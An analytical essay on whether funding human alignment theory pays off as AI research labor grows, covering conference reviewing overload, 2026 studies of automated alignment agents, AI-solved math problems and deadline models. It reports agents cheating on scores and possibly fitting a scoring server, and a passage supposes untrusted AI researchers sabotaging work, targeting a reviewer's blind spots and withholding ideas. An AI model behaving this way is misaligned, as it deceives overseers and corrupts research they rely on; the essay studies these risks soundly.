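Theoretical computer science is already short of people to judge its papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list STOC posted after the November deadline has 1,665.

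The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers for each. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Under the new rules, STOC accepts at most five submissions per author, posts them publicly under the authors' names, and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Videos for every paper would total 550 to 830 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow says the videos will test whether at least one author understands the paper and will make it more trouble to submit papers written with a few prompts. He worries that the videos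 will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, speaks well of a proposal by theory faculty. Departments would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then onward, and would test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. A department could, for example, ask for a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

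All this is good evidence that experts' attention becomes scarce when papers become easy to produce, but it is weaker evidence for funding alignment theorists. People submit papers to STOC partly to get jobs and prestige, so some of the growth in submissions may reflect competition more than useful research. A foundation that buys AI labor doesn't have to reward volume. STOC's organizers also have their own reason to care whether authors understand their work, since researchers meet there and listen to one another's talks.

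AI can do part of the judging as well. STOC lets reviewers use language models to support their judgment but not to replace it. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes a tool that checks the mathematical rigor of papers before submission. The tool sometimes lacks knowledge that specialists share but rarely write down, so it may flag a step they would accept.

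Adding human judges won't be enough if AI output grows much faster than it has at STOC. Suppose a theorist can assess ten AI results a week, or about 500 a year, and AI researchers produce 100,000 a year. Each additional theorist then covers another 0.5%. That could still be valuable, but only if something else has already removed most of the bad results.

### Proofs and experiments as filters

Resolution's founders believe theory can do some of this filtering. They argue that it lets people automate more alignment research, because proofs and experiments screen out different kinds of false progress. For instance, theorists might prove that two AI debaters would do best by being honest, while an experiment shows that training doesn't make them honest in practice. Or debate might do well in every experiment on current models, while an attempt to prove that it works exposes the problem of obfuscated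 arguments.

A second filter can greatly reduce the work left for human judges. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and each filter keeps every good idea and removes 80% of the bad ones. With one filter, people have to read about 21 ideas for every good one. Adding a second filter reduces that to about five if the filters' errors are independent, but leaves it at 21 if both let through the same bad ideas.

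Proofs and experiments miss some of the same mistakes. If people have defined honesty badly, a theorem about honesty and an experiment that measures it may both succeed, since both rely on the bad definition. The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which can't be true of every proof. They concede that their theories will be simplified models, so an experiment could always add confidence, even to a formal proof.

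So far this is a plausible claim by people who are staking a new organization on it, and the founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. They cite a paper in which Bowkis and colleagues raise concerns about mistakes that are very hard to catch. Two of the founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote it.

Even so, the claim strengthens the case for human theory in one respect. Theorists who judge results one at a time soon fall behind, but they can screen any number of AI proposals with a theorem that rules out a whole class of training methods. Such theorems become more valuable as AI labor grows, at least until AI can produce equally good ones.

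### Becoming an expert or improving supervision

If you want AI to solve a problem and expect the difficulty to be overseeing and judging its work, you could research the problem yourself, and so learn to supervise the AI as a professor supervises a graduate student. In a reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post on the multiplicative model, one commenter argues for improving general methods of supervising AI instead, such as debate, formal verification and monitoring a model's reasoning. The commenter expects this to help more, because companies could then use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe. Better general methods would also help people using AI on other problems.

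This last point is strong. If AI researchers divide their work equally among 20 alignment problems, a method that raises their useful output by 5% on every problem adds as much as expertise that doubles their output on one.

The answer was that "the same risk of catastrophe" has no clear meaning, because nobody knows how to measure that risk. Experts' estimates of the probability of doom range from 99% to 0.0001%. Finding out whether a supervision method makes a model safer would require the scientific progress that the first writer wanted to put second. The first writer replied that experts would disagree much less about the risk of a particular model causing a particular catastrophe in a particular deployment, and that companies could compare two plans by how much each worries the safety team.

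Comparing two plans is easier than putting a number on either, but a single mistaken assumption could leave a safety team equally unworried about both, as with the ten papers that share a theory. Better supervision methods don't remove the need for theory here, and many of them, including debate, came from theory. So a foundation that prefers to fund supervision may well end up hiring theorists too, though for different work.

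One participant in the discussion offered a more useful way to choose among projects, recommending three kinds of work before AI takes over most research: supervision methods that make it safe to use AI researchers, problems that AI will do little to speed up, and problems that are hard for AI to speed up now but could become easy to speed up after a few years of work. The participant cited ARC's theoretical work as an example of the last kind. If ARC found a reliable way for a computer to check an explanation of a neural network, AI researchers could generate millions of explanations and discard the bad ones without human judges, so human theory would have made AI labor more valuable.

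If the AIs doing the research can't be trusted, however, people would have to catch deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes, which Carlsmith points out scientific reviewers have rarely needed to do. Reviewers usually rely partly on knowing that a colleague is trying to do good work. Without that knowledge, they can judge only the work itself, which is easiest for formal proofs and hardest for conceptual arguments. A precise human statement of what to prove would become more valuable, because people could accept a computer-checked proof of it even from a hostile AI. The AI's own definitions and arguments would be worth much less, and an additional human judge might not help much, since the AI could aim its errors at whatever that judge overlooks. The AI could also withhold its best ideas. Human conceptual work might then be very valuable, but as a substitute for AI labor that people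 can't safely use.

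## What experiments show about human input to AI researchers

Three studies in 2026 varied how much help people gave to AI research agents and measured the effect. All three concern experimental work, in which the agents receive a score that shows how well they are doing. No such study exists for alignment theory, and the closest evidence comes from mathematics.

### Nine agents and their starting directions

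In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels data and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up better than the weak one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model, about eight times the size of the weak one, had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

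Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including model training.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the server that scored them, so they may have partly fitted their methods to that test.

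The agents' methods did not always work in new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on math problems and 47% on code, which was still twice the human baseline. Another worked on math but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented one step too crudely, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence of what the agents could have achieved with more attempts.

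The researchers also varied what they told the agents at the start. They gave each of the nine agents a different direction, which was only a few words long and deliberately vague. For example, they suggested that one use tools for looking inside models and that another reweight the training data. A second team of nine got no directions. Those agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, progressed more slowly and finished roughly 30 percentage points lower, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

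That is a large gain from very little human effort. But the directions seem to have helped by making the agents differ from one another, which doesn't require deep understanding of the problem. Topics drawn at random from a textbook might have worked as well. The researchers also ran only one team of each kind.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full training runs before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense. Performance also suffered when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, because the ideas clustered around a few approaches and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. And since Claude wrote the ideas, the result is weak evidence about how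 specific ideas from people would affect the agents.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested human ideas directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and seeing the scores. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged so that only methods that improved on every benchmark could score above zero. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

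For comparison, they recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, before paying for the hardware to train the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

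But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. One badly chosen setting can easily ruin an untested training method, and for three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. The agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. I think it mostly shows the value of being able to try again.

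Their other test, which is more relevant to a funder, compared 30 new runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a team benefits from several human ideas at once. They used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Some teams got no human idea, some got one that all five agents shared, and some got five different ones, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, but the differences were within the noise. Five ideas made the search more varied at first, but not after about 20 attempts.

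It is not clear why different starting points helped so much in April and not at all in August. The April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals. The August agents also ran on a newer model and began with a survey of published methods. If the newer model is the reason, agents came to need less steering within four months, which would favor waiting.

Before each run, four other agents wrote a survey of the published research, with a short guide to each method and the settings needed to reproduce it. Every team had this survey, whether or not it also had a human idea to start from. Chen and colleagues therefore say that they tested who should set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

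The agents relied heavily on what people had published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, and they cited some of the same earlier papers.

Chen and colleagues added one more human idea to a large stock that the agents had already read, and it made no difference. In one way this is the right test for the foundation, which is also deciding whether to add a little to a large stock. But the added idea took at most eight hours of work, on a problem that already had good benchmarks. The result is much weaker evidence about two years of work on a problem that nobody has defined well.

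Chen and colleagues also removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, and the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents still knew much of the literature from their training and could search the web, so if the drop is real, it probably understates how much human research helped them. But part of the benefit may have come from how the AI librarians organized the material. The drop could also be mostly chance. In a similar comparison, which tested whether agents should see one another's results, the full setup scored 23.3% rather than 29.4%. Unless the full setup differed between the two comparisons, its score can vary by about six points by chance.

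The human choice of what to measure clearly mattered. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12%). Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and again almost none of the improvement carried over. When agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, their methods worked on a new one. Agents in both Anthropic studies sometimes cheated, which makes the design of the score even more important.

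With well-chosen measures, agents may already be able to help align larger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten failures. Chen and colleagues contrast such measurable failures with problems like eliciting a model's hidden knowledge (the vault problem), where an agent has no accepted score to improve.

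### Agents that build their own test

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create benchmarks for other research agents. This is closer to conceptual work because it involves deciding what to measure, finding suitable material, writing the tasks and grading the answers. Cotton-Barratt counts creating benchmarks as conceptual research for the same reason.

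The agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, revised each benchmark ten times. After each revision, AI models attempted the benchmark's ten tasks, and the agent saw their answers and scores. The goal was low scores, because a benchmark that every model can solve is of little use for measuring progress. An agent could also get low scores by setting impossible tasks, so AI judges rejected any version that was broken, infeasible or useless.

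Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave an AI research agent. One of the requested benchmarks tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. The table compares this benchmark's scores with those from a run in which the agent had no direction and chose its own subject.

| Human direction before the run | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
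|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

One sentence of direction made almost no difference, while detailed direction roughly halved the scores. The agent never saw Nemotron's results, so it had not simply found tricks that defeat the models whose results it saw. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, scored 98 on the benchmark made without direction and 65.9 on the one made with detailed direction. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

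The figures for undirected work come from a single run, and the agent in that run may have picked an easy subject. People who gave detailed direction also supplied the sources, so the experiment cannot show whether the instructions or the sources helped more.

A second test avoids these problems. Li and colleagues had an agent develop a benchmark about hidden bugs in code that trains AI models, and after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. They then split the run into two copies. In one, people told the agent to give solvers a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by whether the original bad behavior was gone. In the other, the agent continued without advice. Muse Spark ended up scoring 64.2 on the benchmark developed with human advice and 88.1 on the one developed without it. Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively. The two copies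 differed only in the advice, but this comparison was also run only once.

Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming the idea. That conclusion is fair for the agent they tested, but Muse Spark 1.1 was no longer Meta's strongest model when the study appeared, and they expect the result to change as models improve. A hard benchmark that satisfies AI judges may also fail to measure anything important. Li and colleagues consider importance the hardest judgment to delegate, and none of their scores measures it.

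The April and October results are consistent if a score can replace detailed guidance. An agent that has a good way to score its work can start from a vague hint and find the missing details by trial and error. If the agent has to construct the measure itself, it gets less feedback to learn from, so people have to supply more of the detail. This is only a guess from three studies that used different models and tasks. If it is right, alignment theory should benefit more from human input than the Anthropic studies suggest, at least until AI gets better at formalization, which Africa expected to take longer than getting better at proofs.

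### Three old questions in mathematics

The formal part of alignment theory is more like mathematics than like any of these experiments. In 2026, AI settled three famous mathematical questions that people had posed long before.

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It tightly limits the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below any number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it has "full confidence" in the proof.

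In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Mathematicians came to believe that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this.

The third question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that under ETH, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In October, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), so no such c exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)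 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Its page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

In all three cases, AI answered a precise question that people had posed. People had made only partial progress on these questions for 27, 80 and 167 years. The same happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's 372 results of 6 October. This is what we would expect if framed problems and AI labor are complements, because the old questions became much more productive once there was enough AI labor to work on them.

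Other human work lost value at the same time. Theorists had cared about ETH mainly because so much followed from it. For example, if ETH is true, then finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. Many theorems show that some problem is hard if ETH, or a stronger version of it, holds. The theorems are still correct, but in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider points out that they now start from a false assumption. They no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard, although the problems may well be hard anyway. Gasarch and two coauthors had just published a book on such results, and Fortnow called its timing bad.

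The refutation has mainly affected what theorists can conclude, because the new algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates that it does no better than trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

Some of the earlier work became more useful, however. Theorists already knew many ways to translate one problem into another, and these translations showed which other problems the new algorithm could help solve. Within two days, Bernardo Subercaseaux had used it to derive a faster simulation for a broad class of computations. The known translations of the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT create too many variables for the algorithm to bring any improvement. Two researchers had also posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI had arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who helped frame the question in 1999, and a third complexity theorist to study the original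 proof and help others understand it.

Alignment theorists who rely on unproved assumptions face the same risk as those who relied on ETH. Someone might prove in 2027 that a training method is safe if some conjecture holds, and an AI might refute the conjecture a year later. Developers would want to know that before using the method, but the grant that funded the proof would have achieved much less than it seemed to.

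The unit distance problem shows that a human framing can also mislead. Erdős's question was useful for 80 years, but the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people's belief in his conjecture probably limited their progress. The AI disproved it with tools that were already known. This supports Charbel-Raphaël's worry that automated researchers could inherit errors from human theory, although the AI did not inherit this one.

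There are two reasons to be cautious about using results in mathematics to judge a grant for alignment theory. First, nobody knows whether the AI systems would have thought of these questions themselves. Companies gave them famous problems, partly because solving those attracts attention, and no control group of systems had to find its own problems.

A grant also adds new questions, but mathematics already has far more than AI can answer. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in October. That implies it was given more than 3,700, most of which are still open, so one more would have made little difference. Alignment theory has far fewer problems precise enough to give to AI, such as ARC's conjecture about circuits. An additional one could therefore be worth much more, provided that it captures something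 that matters for alignment.

### A missing experiment

No trial has tested AI researchers on alignment theory without human definitions and success measures. In both Anthropic studies, people supplied the measures in every run. Li and colleagues let an agent build its own measure, but they had already decided that the measure should assess the abilities of research agents.

Someone could run such a trial now. It might start with twelve poorly defined alignment concerns, such as whether a model that behaves badly is malicious or playing a role. A theorist would spend four weeks on each and write down a definition, a precise question, the approaches that failed and a way to recognize success. Nobody would publish these write-ups, so the agents could not have seen them in training.

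Teams of agents would then work on each concern, half of them with the package and half without. Teams without it would have to write their own definitions and choose their own measures. Some teams would get 100 agent-hours and others 1,000. Each combination of package and hours would be run three times per concern, for a total of 144 runs.

An experiment must vary the amount of AI labor, because theory and AI labor are complements if the benefit of theory grows as labor increases, and substitutes if it shrinks. Suppose that with 100 agent-hours, 10% of the teams without a package and 20% of the teams with one produce a result that survives review. If the figures with 1,000 agent-hours are 20% and 50%, the benefit of the package has grown from 10 percentage points to 30, so theory and labor are complements. If the figures are instead 60% and 65%, the benefit has shrunk to 5 points, so theory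 and labor are substitutes.

The hardest part would be deciding which results are good. The package's own measure can't settle this, since it may be wrong and would favor the teams that had seen it. Other theorists, who don't know which teams had a package, could spend a fixed amount of time trying to break each result, like the breaker in the vault problem. For some concerns, another group could also secretly train models with a known defect, such as a reporter that describes only what the camera shows, and see whether each team's method detects it. But the theorists may share the blind spots of the package's author, and a method that exposes a defect in a small model may fail on a superhuman one.

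At the prices Chen and colleagues give, the packages would cost about $290,000, the agents about $320,000, and ten hours of expert review for each run about $220,000. For about $350,000 more, the trial could also test whether the $24,000 for a theorist's package would be better spent on 6,000 more agent-hours, which is the comparison a funder needs most. This would take one extra run for each concern, with 7,000 agent-hours and no package. The comparison would still slightly undervalue the theorist's work, because any number of later runs can use the same package.

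The trial's result would apply only to the agents available when it was run. A funder who cares about the end of 2028 would want to repeat the trial every six months with new packages to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. Four weeks of work may also be too short to produce the kind of definition that makes theory most valuable.

Even the teams without a package would know decades of mathematics and all published alignment theory. To measure how much that theory helps agents, a developer would have to train a model on data that excludes it. This would be expensive, and it would measure the value of all the theory written so far, whereas the foundation is deciding whether to fund one more theorist.

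## Sequential work, deadlines and saving money for AI labor

A trial could show how much AI agents gain from a theorist's work, but not whether that help would come in time. The two-input model of substitutes and complements also leaves out timing. A method that arrives a month after developers needed it can't help them, and a theorist who starts too early may work on the wrong problem, so the foundation also has to consider when each kind of research does the most good.

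### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five ways timing changes the value of work on threats to humanity's future. The examples in the last column apply them to alignment theory.

| Consideration | Favors | Ord's reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Late work | People see distant problems less clearly | Years spent on a kind of AI that nobody builds |
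| Course setting | Early work | A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes | Showing that a popular method can't work |
| Self-improvement | Early work | Lasting skills pay off for longer | Training people to judge definitions |
| Growth | Early work | Early work can bring in more people and money | A precise problem that attracts mathematicians |
| Serial depth | Early work | Some stages can't begin until others are finished | Finding a better definition after seeing how the first one fails |

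Ord was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he didn't know how to weigh that against the risk of working on the wrong problem. He thought research on a specific risk in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much.

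Those guesses assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If only a few years are left, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait and growth has little time to compound, so by Ord's reasoning people should now do more direct research. But Ord also mentioned, only in passing, that people may later build tools that make the work easier, and cheap AI labor makes this a much stronger reason to wait.

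Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that nobody knows the deadline. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on the problem, but if it comes soon, only people working today can help. He argued that when a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work. An extra year of work then raises that chance about ten times as much if the total is a tenth as large.

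He collected guesses from colleagues and took the medians. By the median guesses, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50, work aimed at the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI. In a second model, where work done now causes more work later, the late case came out ahead by about 50%.

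By the same reasoning, a theory grant probably matters most if AI researchers have little time before the deadline, since they will then make less progress of their own. This assumes that partial progress is useful, so it can fail if a theory is useless until somebody finishes it.

### Work that more people can't speed up

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished alignment research that many people can do in parallel from research that must be done in sequence. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, speeding it up by two years leaves too little time to finish any of the four, even if all the other work gets done. Soares was criticizing researchers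 who speed up AI and defend this by pointing to the alignment research they also produce.

Soares thinks researchers can easily divide up the study of how existing models behave, while work on basic concepts is more sequential. Fields often build on a subtly wrong concept, and researchers may not see the error until they have results that depend on it. ARC's conjecture about circuits is a small example, because ARC reached the current version by finding the flaws in two earlier ones. In the worst case, Soares thinks, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers.

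One commenter replied that engineering goes much faster when more people work on it, as in wartime. The answer was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another commenter doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. If developers can align each system well enough for it to help align the next, they may never need to finish a 25-year sequence.

AI labor changes the problem because it can be faster as well as more plentiful. When research steps must be done in order, adding copies of an AI doesn't shorten the work, but using an AI that finishes each step sooner does. AI might also avoid some human delays, such as waiting for a new generation of researchers, although a model trained on a field's papers may have learned the field's mistakes too.

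Extra copies of an AI agent do help when a step depends on luck. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have the right idea on any day and needs 30 days on average. One of ten independent agents would have it in about three days on average. But agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so they would save less time.

### Twelve steps and a deadline

Suppose a theory requires 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. People need six months per step and AI needs one month. AI that can do this research becomes available at the end of 2028, and the window is the months between then and when developers need the theory.

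If the foundation funds the work for two years, people complete four of the 12 steps and leave eight for AI. Without the grant, AI has to do all 12.

| Window | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 steps complete | 10 steps complete |
| 10 months | 10 steps complete | Finished with 2 months to spare |
| 14 months | Finished with 2 months to spare | Finished with 6 months to spare |

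The head start affects whether the theory is ready in time only if the window lasts at least 8 months but less than 12. If the window is shorter, AI doesn't finish with or without the head start, though developers might still learn enough from ten steps to delay. If it is longer, AI finishes either way, and the grant gives developers four more months to test the result.

Nobody knows how long the window will be. If every length from zero to 24 months is equally likely, the chance that it falls in the decisive range is one in six. If having the finished theory would then raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the head start raises the overall chance by five points. Other assumptions change the result less than one might expect. If an open window is equally likely to close each month, the chance of landing in the decisive range is about 5% when the average window is three months,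 15% when it is a year and 8% when it is three years.

The number of steps is also uncertain, so the head start could matter across a wider range of window lengths. A six-month window is too short for a 12-step theory even with the head start, but if the theory needed only seven to ten steps, the head start would determine whether it was finished in time.

The example also shows how theory and AI labor can be complements at one speed and substitutes at another. Suppose the window is ten months. If AI takes two months per step, it can't finish even the last eight steps in time, so the head start doesn't change the outcome. At one month per step, AI finishes only with the head start. At half a month per step, it finishes all 12 steps without it. Faster AI therefore makes the human work more valuable at first and then less.

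AI also speeds up some steps more than others. Suppose AI needs six months instead of one for two of the first four steps, perhaps because people have to argue over a definition. It would then need 22 months without the grant but still only eight with it. If all window lengths up to 24 months are equally likely, the chance that the grant is decisive rises from 17% to 58%. A theorist can therefore be far more useful working on steps that would take AI a long time than on steps it could do quickly.

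A head start can also do harm. If the four steps lead in the wrong direction and AI researchers follow them for three months before starting again, they need 15 months instead of 12. With a 13-month window, they would miss the deadline because of the grant.

### How long the window might last

The AI Futures Project estimates that, without a slowdown, it will take about 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turned this estimate into a model in which better AI speeds up AI research. In the model, progress is slow at first, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three months.

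Suppose the deadline is the end of those 18 months. By Gan's formulas, the window would be 8 to 12 months only if AI became a competent theorist after making about 10% to 21% of its total gain. If AI reached that level after half the gain, the window would be less than three months.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also points to a short window, since it predicts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. Its author spent about a week on the question and considers the forecast's model very uncertain.

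Governments or companies could lengthen the window by slowing down. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading developers stopped advancing, their closest rival would need about a year to catch up. In the case with a three-month window, a six-month pause would extend it to nine months, enough for AI to finish only with the human head start. A one-year pause would extend it to 15 months, enough for AI to finish without it. The prospect of a pause can therefore raise or lower the value of theory, depending on how long the pause would last.

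The window may also be shorter for outsiders than for AI companies. If a company releases its best research model four months after it starts using it internally, a 14-month window for the company is a 10-month window for everyone else. An outside group would then need the head start even though the company wouldn't.

### Which theory keeps its value

Theory can lose value if AI develops in a way that makes it irrelevant, if someone refutes an assumption it relies on, or if AI becomes able to reproduce it cheaply. In the last case, the theory can remain true and useful. But if a lemma costs $50,000 to prove in 2027 and AI can prove it in an hour for $50 in 2028, already having the proof in 2028 saves only $50 and an hour.

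Routine proofs and variations on known methods are therefore likely to lose value fastest. Engineering-heavy projects are also likely to lose value quickly, and Nikola Jurkovic suggested in reply to Nesov that researchers delay them until engineering is cheap. Africa expects experienced researchers with good judgment to become much more valuable as research becomes cheaper to carry out. He wants funders to stop paying for the capacity to implement ideas.

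A definition should last longer if people have tested it against many cases, especially if the testing involved experts who disagreed. AI can produce objections quickly, but people still need time to read them and change their minds. A negative result about a whole class of methods stays useful as long as AI researchers would otherwise try those methods.

One researcher who studies how to detect unusual behavior inside models has worried publicly about working on something that AI will soon do better. The researcher suggested working on problems that are hard to automate but whose solutions would let AI do more, such as deciding what counts as a good explanation. But conceptual work is difficult without experiments to learn from, and the researcher was not confident enough in their forecasts of what AI will automate early to recommend a very different mix of projects.

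Gan models the related decision of when a company should stop improving its AI for 12 months to do more safety research. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without the pause. If knowledge lasts and research stays equally productive, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk to 15%. That is still the best time if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of the knowledge fades as AI improves, the best time is about two months in, but waiting barely helps. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. The best time is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

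Early research does well here because research makes every later model safer but doesn't protect earlier ones. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) likewise finds that a company diverting computing power from customers to safety research should divert more of it early, unless that research becomes productive very quickly.

A foundation has reason to be careful about applying these results to theory. A method for supervising superhuman AI may protect nobody until such AI exists, so having it early brings fewer benefits before then. A threefold rise in productivity is also small compared with what many expect from AI labor. Finally, the risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's assumptions, not from measurements.

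### Spending now or saving

Two years of a theorist's time at $150 an hour costs about $600,000. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported for their agents, the same money buys 150,000 agent-hours today. If the foundation invests the money instead, and it doubles by the end of 2028 while the price falls to a tenth, the foundation could buy 3 million agent-hours. If the money doubles but the price rises tenfold because computing power is scarce, the foundation could buy only 30,000.

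But 3 million agent-hours mostly means more agents at once, about 500 of them working around the clock for eight months. If the remaining steps must be done one after another, most of those agents will have little to do. Saved money can replace a head start only if it buys faster researchers, or if many attempts at the same step help. And the money helps only if developers will sell their best AI labor, which is an assumption.

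The strongest case for saving concerns philanthropy in general. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss why large donors might spend most of their money during a period of very rapid AI progress. Investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers would remove the hiring problems that slow organizations' growth. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the case for saving might fail if donors have to learn through a sequence of real-world actions, an example of Ord's serial depth, because no amount of AI thinking could speed this up.

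Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that other donors already own AI stocks too. Suppose a donor could provide half of a year's philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion now. If the donor waits until everyone's investments have grown tenfold, it will have $10 billion, but other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, which would reduce its share to about 1%. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might spend 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N suggests 30% to 50%, partly because new organizations need time to learn what works and to earn trust.

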